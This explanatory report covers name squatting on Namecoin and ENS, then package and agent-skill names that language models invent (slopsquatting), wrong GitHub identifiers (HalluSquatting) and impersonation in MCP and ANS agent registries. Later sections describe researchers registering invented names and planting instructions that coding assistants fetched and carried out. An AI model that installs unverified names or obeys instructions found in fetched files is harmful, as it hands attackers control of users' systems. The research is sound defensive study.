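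Kalodner and colleagues estimated squatting separately, because a website that doesn't work is not proof of it. Squatters advertised by storing their contact details in a name's record, and the same text appeared under thousands of names. The team treated any record that occurred about ten times or more as a squatter's, and so attributed at least 76% of .bit names to squatters. It found at most about 250 names that had passed from a squatter to an ordinary user, so the squatters seem to have earned little.

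Bonneau (2015), in *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, wrote that Namecoin officially considered squatting a non-issue. Namecoin now tells users that its developers oppose trademark infringement and do not endorse squatting, but can't prevent the sale of names. A company has to be able to move a name to a new key when an employee leaves, and the software can't distinguish that from a sale.

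### How an ENS name works

ENS opened in May 2017 on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called smart contracts. Three kinds of contract handle a name such as bob.eth: the registrar sells it, the registry records its owner and its resolver, and the resolver stores its data, usually the address of Bob's wallet. When Alice types bob.eth into her wallet software, the software finds the resolver in the registry, gets Bob's address from the resolver, and prepares a payment to that address. The lookups are free, but Alice pays a fee to send the money.

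Each .eth name is a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique item that one account holds and can sell on a marketplace such as OpenSea. Whoever holds the token controls the name. Some agent registries on Ethereum also issue identities as NFTs.

ENS first sold names by sealed-bid auction. The winner paid the second-highest bid as a deposit and could get it back after a year by giving up the name. About 93% of names went for the minimum of 0.01 ether, Ethereum's currency, so hoarding cost little beyond tying up some money. In May 2019 ENS switched to yearly rent. A name of five or more characters has since cost $5 a year, a four-character name $160 and a three-character name $640.

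ENS also gave the owners of short domain names a head start, as ICANN does with new domain endings. They made 344 claims for matching .eth names, and ENS approved 193. It then auctioned the remaining short names. One of them, amazon.eth, sold for 100 ether, or about $20,000 at the time.

The holder of an expired .eth name has 90 days to renew it. After that, anyone can register the name by paying a temporary premium on top of the rent. The premium now starts at about $100 million and halves every day, so it is about $6,100 after two weeks and disappears after 21 days. The name therefore goes to whoever will pay the most for it, not to whoever acts fastest, as happens with expired domain names.

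### What rent did to squatting

The ENS registry stores only hashes of names, so researchers have to reconstruct the list of names. For *Challenges in Decentralized Name Management* (2022), Xia, Wang and colleagues hashed dictionary words and popular domain names and looked for matches in the contracts' public logs. Together with lists of names that ENS had published, this recovered 90.1% of the .eth names registered by September 2021.

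The team counted an account as a squatter if it held two or more names that matched popular websites with different owners, such as google.eth and mcdonalds.eth. It found 15,117 squatted names in 2,005 accounts. The team also generated 764 million misspellings of 100,000 popular domains and found 28,189 of them in ENS, bringing the total to 43,306 names.

Both methods can mislabel people. The first would count a collector of fruit names who holds apple.eth and orange.eth as a squatter, since Apple and the telecoms company Orange are different firms. With 764 million candidates, some matches are bound to be coincidences. The first method also misses squatters who hold only one brand name in each account.

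Xia and colleagues then counted every name that these accounts had ever held and found 321,459 "suspicious" names. By that count 56% of active .eth names were suspicious, but the method assumes that a person who squats once squats every time. When only exact matches with popular websites were counted, the share was 2.3%. The paper also reports that over 64.5% of the 15,117 names were still active, which would put the share nearer 4.4%. Either way, it was far lower than on Namecoin, where it was more than 30%.

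Annual rent is the most likely reason. In November 2018, when hoarding was nearly free, one account had registered more than 40,000 names. Keeping them at $5 each per year would have cost $200,000 a year, and by September 2021 the account held none. Namecoin's names also expire, but a squatter can renew them for almost nothing.

### Lookalikes of popular ENS names

If a person mistypes a .eth name in a wallet and a squatter has registered the misspelling, the payment goes to the squatter's address. The squatter does not need a website or any further deception, and nobody can reverse the payment once the blockchain has recorded it.

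Muzammil, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Typosquatting 3.0*, collected 4.9 million names and 200 million transactions from ENS, Unstoppable Domains and ADA Handles, a naming system on the Cardano blockchain. They had no record of which names people look up, so they estimated popularity by dividing each wallet's transactions by the number of names pointing to it. They took the names of the 10,000 highest-ranked wallets from each of the two larger systems, and about a thousand ADA Handles. For each name of five or more characters, they searched for later registrations that differed by a typing error, a hyphen or a plural.

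| System | Popular names | With at least one lookalike | Lookalikes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 10,711 | 3,920 (37%) | 25,396 |
| Unstoppable Domains | 12,026 | 701 (6%) | 1,137 |
| ADA Handles | 931 | 191 (21%) | 396 |

The team got a similar result from a list that did not depend on transactions. Of the ENS and Unstoppable names that popular Twitter accounts advertised, 38% had a lookalike. Squatters had registered 17 lookalikes of hayden.eth, which belongs to the inventor of a cryptocurrency exchange, including hayd3n.eth and hyden.eth. Few holders protect themselves by registering lookalikes of their own names. Only 13 of the 10,711 popular ENS names were held in the same wallet as one of their lookalikes.

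Not all of these lookalikes are attacks. The wallet that had received money from the most senders (1,141) held 112 names made of digits, such as 0x1861.eth, and the method classed some of these as copies of 0x186d.eth. Collectors trade number names, and two of them can easily differ by one character. The method also labelled qwerky.eth a misspelling of qw3rky.eth because the version with the digit was more popular and came first.

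### How many payments went astray

The blockchain records that one account paid another, but not whether the sender typed a name, because the wallet looks up the name before it creates the payment. Muzammil and colleagues asked wallet makers for lookup records and got none, so they had to infer mistakes from the payments.

The $1,790 average covers every payment to the wallets behind the lookalike names, including ordinary income and money sent through the owners' other names, so it isn't an estimate of the average mistaken payment. The median was $127, so a few large payments raise the average.

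The second method looks for senders who paid both the popular name's wallet and the lookalike's wallet. For ENS, it found 483 pairs of names where such a sender used a personal wallet and 1,899 where the sender was the exchange Coinbase. Lookalikes received an average of $1,862 (median $95) from the personal wallets and $1,999 (median $241) from Coinbase.

The Coinbase cases are much weaker evidence. Coinbase pays out from addresses that many customers share, so the payments to the two wallets may come from different people. A squatter who buys ether on Coinbase and moves it to their own wallet also creates a transfer that looks like a victim's payment. The paper's most striking example has the same weakness. It involves about $70,000 that went from Coinbase to the holders of five lookalikes of vitalik.eth, the name of Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin. The team found no personal wallet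 that had paid both Buterin and one of his imitators. Some of the $70,000 may be lost donations, but blockchain data can't distinguish them from the holders' own money.

The personal-wallet cases are more convincing but still not certain, because one person may have good reason to pay two people with similar names. The method also misses anyone who paid only the lookalike, such as a first-time donor who mistyped the name and never noticed.

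### Names that outlive their owners

The owner of an expired domain usually learns that it has expired when the website and email stop working. An expired .eth name kept working under ENS's original rules. The resolver did not erase its records and wallets did not check the expiry date, so payments continued to reach the old owner until someone else registered the name and changed the address.

Xia and colleagues called this a record persistence attack and found 22,716 expired .eth names exposed to it, 3.7% of all names in their data. These names or their subdomains still had records. One was thisisme.eth, which had given free subdomains such as alice.thisisme.eth to 706 people. Its operators had promised to pay for renewals but let it expire in May 2020, and the researchers registered it to keep it safe. The count measures exposure rather than theft, since many of the old addresses may never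 have received another payment.

In a second 2024 paper, *Panning for gold.eth*, Muzammil, Wu and colleagues looked for actual losses. They examined 3.1 million ENS names and found 241,283 that a new owner had registered after expiry. Three accounts had registered 5,070, 3,165 and 2,421 expired names. About 20,000 names were bought on the day the premium on them ended, which suggests that buyers were watching for them.

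The previous wallets behind expired names that were re-registered had received $69,980 on average, compared with $21,400 for a random sample of expired names that nobody took. Buyers may have been looking for names with a steady income, but they may also have wanted good names, which busy users may have been more likely to choose in the first place. Of the re-registered names, 7.4% were dictionary words, against 0.9% in the sample. Only 8% of re-registered names ever appeared for sale on OpenSea, so quick resale was not the usual aim.

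The method for finding mistaken payments is stricter than in the typosquatting study. Suppose Ann let a name lapse and Ben registered it. The team looked for a sender who had paid Ann's wallet only while the name pointed to it, paid Ben's only while he owned the name, and never paid Ann again. Such a sender probably relied on the name and did not know it had changed hands. One account paid the owner of profittrailer.eth 46 times, paid ten more times after the name expired, then paid the new owner once and stopped.

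This produced 2,633 payments averaging $1,877 across 940 names. Excluding Coinbase leaves 1,617 payments from 195 personal wallets, an average of about eight per wallet. A sender who pays the wrong person usually learns of it and stops, as with profittrailer.eth, so a sender who made eight payments to the new owner may have intended them. The other 1,016 payments apparently came from six Coinbase addresses and have the weakness already described.

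The true number could also be higher. The method leaves out customers who first paid after the change of owner, for example by following an old link, and regular customers who paid the new owner once by mistake and then paid the old owner directly. Muzammil and colleagues put the average profit from taking an expired name at $4,700, but this can only apply to the new owners who received such payments, and they held about 0.4% of the re-registered names.

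Payments to a name that has changed hands can reach the wrong person even if the new owner is honest. A buyer who seems to represent the software project Gnosis paid about $12,000 for gno.eth, a sensible name for the project, after a stranger had let it expire. Anyone who still uses that name to pay the stranger now pays the buyer instead.

### Names that never expire

Unstoppable Domains sells names under endings such as .crypto and .nft that do not expire, so no stranger can wait for one to lapse and collect the payments sent to it. A buyer may still receive payments meant for the seller, but the seller knows about the sale and can warn people.

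Permanent names also have drawbacks. Kalodner and colleagues point out that if an owner loses the key, nobody can ever change the name or register it again. A squatter can also pay once and hold a name indefinitely. Among wallets with at least one lookalike name, the largest holder on Unstoppable Domains had 6,963 names and the largest on ENS had 3,099.

The typosquatting study found that squatters had targeted a smaller share of names on Unstoppable Domains, where names never expire, than on ENS (6% against 37%). This does not show that permanent names attract fewer squatters, because ENS is older and better known, and squatters had targeted 21% of popular ADA Handles, which also never expire.

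Expiry with a real fee returns abandoned and hoarded names to the market, but some of those names still receive payments meant for someone else. Permanent names avoid that danger but leave squatters in place.

### Wallets without warnings

The wallet is the last program that could stop a mistaken payment. In 2024 the typosquatting team tested Coinbase and seven software wallets, sending $12.52 in total to squatters. They first paid lookalikes without having paid the genuine names, to test whether the wallets had a list of known squatters. They then paid a genuine name followed by its lookalike, to test whether the wallets detected the resemblance. Every payment went through without a specific warning. Eternl and Bitcoin.com displayed the same general reminder to check the address for every name, genuine or not.

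In their study of expired names, Muzammil and colleagues tested seven wallets, including MetaMask, Coinbase and Trust Wallet, and none warned that a name had expired.

The missing checks would be easy to build. A wallet could remember the names its user has paid and warn when a new name differs from one of them by a single typing error. It could also use public records to warn when a name has recently expired or changed owner. Neither check needs a central authority or stops a user who wants to go ahead. A false alarm would delay the user by a few seconds, whereas a false alarm at a registry like npm can make an honest author lose a package.

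### No court, by design

ENS has no equivalent of a UDRP panel to which a trademark owner can take a complaint about a squatter. Oxford Information Labs' *Understanding the Collision Risks* (2025) found no such process at any of the blockchain naming services it examined. Of the 6.4 million names it compared with domain disputes, 1,456 matched a string that a trademark owner had already won under the UDRP. Huawei, for instance, recovered huaweipay.com, but somebody has registered huaweipay.eth. A court could still order a squatter to hand over a name, but only after identifying the person behind an anonymous account.

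The study's larger count of 66,718 names with possible references to well-known brands is less reliable. Audi, Ford and SAP were among the most frequent matches, but their letters also appear in ordinary words such as audio, affordable and sapphire. Only 207 names matched a brand exactly, partly because some services block certain trademarks at registration.

Holders see the lack of a court as the main benefit. Kalodner and colleagues cite the shutdown of wikileaks.org and the US government's seizures of domain names in 2011 as reasons why activists want names that nobody can take away. On a smaller scale, npm gave the name kik to a company against its holder's wishes and removed floatdrop's packages by mistake. Someone who holds the key to a .eth name can collect donations through it without depending on a registrar's judgement or the accuracy of its spam filter.

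The same paper explains why a rule against squatters tends to help censors. Some Namecoin users proposed letting anyone take over a name by paying a fee to its owner or to the system. Squatters would lose names that other people wanted, but a government could also pay the fee to silence a critic. Without such a rule, the censor is at a disadvantage, because WikiLeaks could use any free name containing "wikileaks", and nobody can buy them all in advance.

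This argument applies better to publishers than to banks. Readers who follow a link will accept almost any name, but a bank's customers type the name they expect, and a thief may value that name more than the bank does. Kalodner and colleagues themselves observe that a fraudster might outbid Bank of America for its name at auction.

Xia and colleagues noted that a group of core members could change ENS's main contracts if they all agreed, and that this had helped the project fix serious faults. Name holders therefore rely on that group not to use its power over individual names.

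### New expiry rules

ENS has since redesigned its contracts as ENSv2, which changes part of what happens when a name expires. The project's governing body, whose token holders vote on proposals, considered the prices and the shorter renewal period in ENS DAO's *[EP 6.43] [Social] ENSv2 Pricing*. Voting on the upgrade itself was due to end on 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ENS DAO Weighs .eth Upgrade That Would Halt New Registrations* (2026).

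| Rule for .eth names | Original ENS | ENSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price, five or more characters | $5 | $8 |
| The same, for six years paid at once | $5 | $4.50 |
| Time to renew after expiry | 90 days | 28 days |
| Name works during that time | Yes | No |
| Premium period for new buyers | 21 days | 21 days |

The most useful change is that an expired name stops working while its owner can still renew it. A sender whose payment fails knows something is wrong and can tell the owner. According to *ETH Registrar*, ENS's documentation for the new contracts, anyone can renew a name on its owner's behalf, so a worried customer could pay the $8. To make up for the shorter deadline, existing names get a free 62-day extension when the upgrade takes effect.

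Not everyone sees the warning. A new buyer can take the name after 28 days by paying the premium, or after 49 days without it. A customer who pays an invoice every three months could pay the old owner in January and the new one in April without seeing a failed payment in between. Only the wallet could catch the change, by comparing the name's current address with the one it last paid.

The new prices may do little to deter hoarding. A squatter who keeps 1,000 names for six years pays $27,000 with the discount, down from $30,000, while someone who registers one name for one year pays $3 more than before.

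## Names that language models invent, 2023 to 2026

A squatter on npm or ENS usually has to guess how people will misspell or misremember a real name. Language models create a different opportunity, because a programmer who asks one for a library, an add-on or a web address sometimes gets a name that nobody has registered. Whoever registers that name first reaches everyone who follows the advice. When the name is for a software package, people call this slopsquatting. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025, in a conversation about package registries' logs of failed lookups.

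### Why the names look right

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Unless it uses a search tool, it does not check whether the names it writes exist. Package names follow conventions, so a model can easily produce a likely name that no package has. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like @ember/service, which look like npm packages but come inside Ember's main package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, and all of them treated four such modules as separate packages.

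Training text is another likely source. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, or by the name a program uses to load it. Python programmers install scikit-learn but write `import sklearn`. Models from different companies learn from much the same web pages, which would explain why they often invent the same name. Churilov offered these as possible explanations but did not test them.

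Language models choose among likely words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that very high temperatures made invented package names far more common, but that restricting a model to its most likely words did not reduce them. For many questions, the invented name is the model's most likely answer. Of the invented Python package names, 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

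Unlike a typing error, an invented name often isn't close to any real name, so npm's similarity rule and most lookalike detectors miss it. Spracklen and colleagues compared 76,489 invented Python names with the closest real package name. Only 13.4% were within two character changes, and 48.6% were at least six away.

Of the 104 names that all five models invented in Churilov's study, 54 were one character away from a registered package. Such closeness can be a coincidence, because PyPI, the Python registry, holds about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a short invented name can easily resemble an obscure real one. Filters that compare new names only with popular packages would still miss many of these invented names.

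### Invented packages

The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the attack in 2023. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* summarises a later test in which he put 2,500 programming questions to several models. The answers repeatedly included huggingface-cli, a Python package that did not exist. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automatic mirrors inflate download counts, and some people may have guessed the name themselves, so the total doesn't show how many people followed a model's advice.

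At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large study of package names that language models invent. They gave 16 models two sets of tasks, one from Stack Overflow and one based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

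The team then took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same name all ten times, and in 39% it never gave that name again. A squatter would want the repeated names, because the next person who asks a similar question is likely to get them too. Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

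In April 2026 Churilov asked five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best of them did no better than the best model of 2024, but DeepSeek's open model now did as well as the commercial ones. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low.

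Attackers appear to have registered few of these names. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had gained a package within roughly six months, and one of those packages contained malware. For most of that time, the list of 104 names that all five models invented was publicly available by mistake. One of those names gained a package, as did 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, which is almost the same share. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large increase, from 1% to about 10%.

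The 1% also leaves out earlier squatting. Churilov dropped 161 candidate names because packages with those names already existed when the model produced them, and some of those packages may have belonged to squatters. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A tool that only checks whether a package exists would therefore approve them. At least 23 of the names in Churilov's study had previously hosted malware that the registries removed.

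### Skills that do not exist

A skill is a set of written instructions, stored in a SKILL.md file, that teaches an agent to do one task. Anthropic published the standard for skills in December 2025, and by mid-2026 one catalogue, SkillsMP, listed more than 1.7 million of them. That is too many to browse, so users often ask the agent to recommend a skill and then let it install the one it names. Because the agent follows the skill's instructions, a malicious skill can do harm without containing any code.

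In *Skills That Don't Exist*, published in July 2026, Yuan, Guo and colleagues sent 15,000 requests to 12 configurations, four of them models used directly and eight agents. They based 10,000 requests on the descriptions of popular skills, so a correct answer existed for each. The other 5,000 came from questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. All but one configuration could search the web. The team counted a name as invented only if it was missing from both the skill registries and GitHub.

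| Configuration | Different names given | Invented | Rate | Requests with no skill named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no search | 2,051 | 753 | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5,771 | 2,965 | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4-mini | 1,231 | 287 | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-mini | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
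| OpenCode with Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 4,389 | 1,208 | 27.5% | 69.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 3,770 | 1,100 | 29.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.5 9B | 4,551 | 1,719 | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| OpenCode with Granite 3.3 8B | 4,874 | 2,693 | 55.3% | 69.0% |
| OpenCode with Ministral-3 8B | 4,830 | 2,994 | 62.0% | 81.8% |

The rate counts each name once, however often a system recommends it:

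$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{different invented names}}{\text{all different names the system gave}}$$

If a system recommends one real skill 900 times and ten invented skills once each, its rate is 10 out of 11 distinct names, or 91%, although only about 1% of its recommendations are wrong. The table therefore doesn't show how likely a particular recommendation is to be false. The rates also aren't directly comparable with those for packages, which count every mention, although Yuan and colleagues compare them.

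The forum questions produced a higher rate than the skill descriptions (43.1% against 29.4%). Part of the gap may come from the study's design, which required the answer to be the name of a skill even though many people on the forums were asking for any tool or plugin. A model that answered ublock-origin, the name of a well-known ad blocker, may have given good advice for the original question, but the answer is still dangerous if a squatter publishes a skill under that name.

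Web search was of limited help. A search for file-system-operations, another invented skill, returns many pages about file systems, which shows that the phrase is meaningful but not that anyone has published a skill under that name.

Invented skill names also recur. Yuan and colleagues sent each of 500 requests ten times to each of seven configurations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented names for a request, its most frequent invention appeared in 7.8 of the 10 runs on average. For the smaller open models, the figure was 1.5 to 2. Six models independently invented the same name for one request.

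Across all configurations, the team reports 5,669 different invented names, 410 of them from more than one configuration. These totals are hard to reconcile with the table, whose rows add up to 18,338. Even if all 12 configurations had produced every shared name, the rows would add up to at most 5,259 + 12 × 410 = 10,179. The totals may cover only part of the data, so the figures on shared names are less reliable than the rates for each configuration.

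The median invented name was six character changes away from the nearest real skill in a catalogue of 22,805, and only 9.3% were close enough for a typical typosquatting filter to catch. When asked to check the names, the models rejected about 90% of them, real and invented, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Spracklen and colleagues had found that three of four models could recognise invented packages more than 75% of the time. The difference may be because skills are newer than most of the models' training data.

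Yuan and colleagues tested whether an invented name could lead to an installation by publishing a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code often produced. In an isolated test environment, Claude Code recommended the skill again and, when told to install it, found the team's version on GitHub and installed it.

### Giving the model real names

Retrieval was the most effective defence that Yuan and colleagues tried. Before the model answers, a program searches an index of real skills for the ten closest to the request and tells the model to recommend only from those. Across four open models and 2,000 requests, retrieval cut the average rate of invented skill names from 40.8% to 3.2%. Asking a model to review its own answer cut the rate only to 33.2%, and most of that reduction came from the model naming no skill at all.

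Even with retrieval, the models rarely named the right skill. The best of the four, Nemotron-Cascade-2, did so 16% of the time, down from 20.7% without retrieval. Two weaker models improved from about 2% to between 13% and 15%. The measure is strict, because naming a different real skill that does the same job counts as a failure. The test covered only models small enough to run on a single machine, so it is weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

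Retrieval also helps with packages, though less. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval reduced the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Three of six other methods made the problem worse.

Another option is to accept a name only if two systems produce it independently. In the skill study this removed 92.8% of the invented names, but also more than half of the real ones.

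### Real projects under the wrong name

An assistant can also give the wrong identifier for something that exists. Users remember the short name of a project, but GitHub also needs the name of the account that owns it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models asked to fetch recently popular projects named the wrong account about 92% of the time. If nobody holds the wrong identifier, an attacker can register it and receive the requests, which the team calls HalluSquatting.

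The same thing happened with skills. The assistant OpenClaw tried 140 times to install 14 skills by their displayed names, and arrived at an unregistered identifier 127 times (91%). The test used skills whose names seemed likely to cause trouble, so this is not the typical rate.

To see whether the mistake could lead to a takeover, Spira and colleagues registered harmless copies of a project and a skill, and added malicious instructions only on their own machines. The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts on six coding assistants and in 40% to 100% on three personal assistants, with 10 or 20 attempts per test. The assistant chose the identifier, fetched the files and carried out the instructions in them, whereas in the npm typosquatting cases a person typed the wrong name.

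Assistants got identifiers wrong much less often when they searched first. In tests of the coding assistant Cursor CLI, the setup that searched in 99% of attempts got the identifier wrong 12% of the time, while the one that searched in 2% of attempts got it wrong 98% of the time.

### Invented and placeholder web addresses

Models invent web addresses too. Unit 42 asked models about many brands and collected millions of links, a significant number of which led to unregistered domains. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through 'phantom squatting'* (2026) reports two cases in which attackers had registered such domains, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's. Security filters tend to let a new domain through because it has no bad record, so newcomers do not face what Friedman and Resnick call "dues".

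Some dangerous addresses come from people who write documentation. They often use a made-up domain as a placeholder, and if it is an ordinary domain, anybody can buy it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such domains in 349 agent skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The domains sent some visitors to scams and hid the redirects from others. The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) describes a placeholder domain that now shows Windows users a ClickFix page.

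A person reading the instructions will usually recognise a placeholder address, but an agent may open it as one of the steps. Whoever wrote the instructions could have avoided the problem by using example.com, which internet standards reserve for documentation so that nobody can buy it.

### What registries have done

Reserving a name that language models invent would stop squatters from using it, and PyPI already does this for some names that people install by mistake. A discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserved namespaces in Python, quotes PyPI's rule against names that its administrators have prohibited. One such name is requirements.txt, which people install when they leave out an option.

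These rules also block some invented names. When Churilov sent PyPI the list of names that all five models had invented, PyPI's security staff replied that its existing rules already blocked all but 41 of the more than 100 Python names. On npm, 13 of the names that models suggested led to harmless placeholders that npm had put there after removing malware.

In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a Python developer announced a volunteer project to register package names beginning with "mcp-" before attackers did. One respondent suggested asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead, and another argued that the responsibility lay with people who trust the models.

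Reserving names cannot cover every invention, because most invented names come from only one model. In Yuan and colleagues' repetition test, the 500 most frequent names made up 57% of all inventions. They chose the names and measured the coverage on the same answers, so the share would probably be lower for new questions. A registry's logs of failed lookups are a better source, because they show which missing names people and agents request. The registry could also repeat Churilov's survey for each new generation of models, since the original cost about $1,160 in model fees.

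Waiting periods such as GitHub's for npm packages would do little to stop a squatter who registers an invented name, since models may keep suggesting it for months. In mid-2025 a group of accounts registered 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) explains that administrators learned of them from a user whose model had recommended a project that did not exist. PyPI thought the registrations might be a rehearsal for an attack. A malware scanner finds nothing in an empty project, and a tool that checks only a project's age will rate it as safer over time. PyPI barred new accounts from using the group's email provider.

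Exact identifiers offer stronger protection. Churilov found that models invented packages inside @opentelemetry, a scope that already holds 170 real ones. Strangers cannot publish there, so anyone who tries to install an invented package gets an error. A scope helps only if the model names the right one, and the GitHub results show that models guess owners badly. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that agents look up every skill in an authenticated index and refuse any name that does not lead to a specific SKILL.md file. The Model Context Protocol registry already puts a verified GitHub account or domain in each name, but an agent still has to get the full name from the registry, not from memory.

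Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub let only one account use each project name. That would bring back the race to register names first, which scopes were meant to end, and it would cause trouble for the many developers who copy a project under its original name to work on it.

No registry of skills or agents appears to have adopted reserved names or compulsory lookups. ClawHub, the skill registry that OpenClaw uses, came closest, telling Spira and colleagues in May 2026 that it was evaluating whether to reserve high-risk names, check new names for resemblance to existing ones, and confirm a skill's identity before installation. It added that a squatted name was not enough for an attack, because it also scans skills for malicious content. GitHub replied that registering an available name is expected behaviour and that the fault lay with the models and the assistants. The model makers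 Anthropic and OpenAI and the assistant maker Cursor ruled the report outside their bug bounty programmes.

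## Impersonation in the first public agent registries, 2025 and 2026

In several agent registries, anyone can impersonate a bank by typing its name into a listing. Squatting on names that language models invent takes more work, because the squatter must first find out which names the models keep producing. The main naming systems for agents are the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the Agent Name Service (ANS) and the Agent Cards of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, and each checks something different before accepting a name.

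### Names in the official MCP registry

An MCP server is a program that connects an AI application to an outside service, such as a company's customer database. The official MCP registry opened in late 2025 and is still in preview. It stores a short record of each server's name, where to find it and how to start it.

Every name starts with a namespace that the publisher must own, such as io.github.alice for the GitHub user alice or com.example for the owner of example.com. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a domain owner claims a namespace by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, putting the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signing the login request with the private key. The registry fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

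A company on GitHub has its own namespace, where only the organisation's owners can now publish. Ordinary members could once publish there too, so any of them could overwrite the company's servers. The standard login cannot yet read a user's role in an organisation, so it gives even an owner only a personal namespace. To publish under the company's name, owners have to use an automated GitHub workflow or a special access token. A developer who skips that step could end up publishing the company's genuine server under a personal name that looks no different from a stranger's.

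Each full name is unique, but the publisher freely chooses the part after the slash, so alice can publish io.github.alice/paypal. An impersonator can also open a GitHub account with a brand in its name, or combosquat by buying a domain that adds a word to the brand. In either case, the registry correctly confirms that the impersonator owns the namespace.

The MCP Registry's rules against impersonation are stricter than its enforcement. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid developers to post servers in a way that falsely implies a link with a third party. But its *Moderation Policy* gives only four grounds for removal: illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. The policy's examples of illegal content include copyright violations but not trademark infringement. Publishers can appeal against a removal by opening an issue on GitHub, but a company that wants an impostor's listing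 removed has no procedure to follow. The policy also advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", since volunteers support the project.

When staff remove a server, they mark it as deleted, but its record stays available, and each marketplace that copied the listing decides whether to drop it. None of these rules makes a name expire.

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists two faults in the ownership checks from 2026. One let a publisher skip a check whenever an outside package registry was too busy to answer.

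### Three versions of ANS

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed names that describe the agent. The name `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa` gives the protocol, the agent's own name, what it does, its provider, its version and an optional tag. A registration authority would check the legal entity behind each applicant before a certificate authority issued a certificate, and the agent would have to renew its registration periodically.

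Several companies might have a claim to the name AcmeCorp, though. Huang and colleagues recommended that an authority similar to ICANN manage such names and resolve disputes, but they did not create one. A lookup would return the newest compatible version of an agent, so if two parties managed to register under the same provider name, the one with the higher version number would receive the requests, as in dependency confusion on npm.

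The 2026 revision by Courtney and colleagues replaced the provider word with a domain name. Each domain has only one holder, so the names are unique without a new authority. The legal entity check became optional. An applicant must supply only a domain it controls, a version number, at least one address where the agent answers, and a certificate request. It can add a certificate that names its organisation, or a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies. Either one is meant to raise its score with outside rating services.

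The applicant must also choose a display name of up to 64 characters. Directories show this name to people, but it is not part of the identifier, and the proposal does not require anyone to check it. An agent at an obscure domain could therefore appear in a directory as "First National Bank".

The revision handles changes of domain ownership well. Registrations expire, and the authority tests control of the domain again at every renewal and new version. If the tests keep failing because the domain has lapsed, the authority treats this as a security event and revokes the registration. It must also revoke the old registration when a different operator registers an agent at the same domain. A buyer of an expired domain would have to register again, unlike the buyer of an expired .eth name, who could take over its payments at once.

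These safeguards detect changes, but an impersonator doesn't need to change anything. Outside monitors compare an agent's live records with the log, and the authority can hide the agent from directories if several monitors report a mismatch. An impersonator's records match because the impersonator registered them. A cautious client can run three levels of checks, called Bronze, Silver and Gold, but a fraudster with a lookalike domain can pass all three. The Gold level confirms that the registration is in the log and that nobody has altered it.

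Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration, fees and the allocation of names to a future paper on governance. Their proposal is an individual draft, not an IETF standard. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, accepted the Agent Name Service (ANS) on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026).

GoDaddy, the large domain registrar that employs Courtney, already runs a registry based on the revised design. According to its *Discover Verified AI Agents*, GoDaddy checks the customer's account if the domain is held there, while an applicant with a domain from another registrar proves control by placing a code in the domain's DNS records. The agent then receives two certificates and an entry in the public log.

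The same page promises "No more uncertainty about who operates an agent". However, GoDaddy's launch statement, in Zawya's *GoDaddy creates global trusted identity naming system for AI agents*, offers proof of domain ownership for every agent but proof of the organisation only for agents that go through extended verification. Every agent in the registry gets an "ANS-verified" badge, as TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* reports, so the badge alone confirms only domain ownership.

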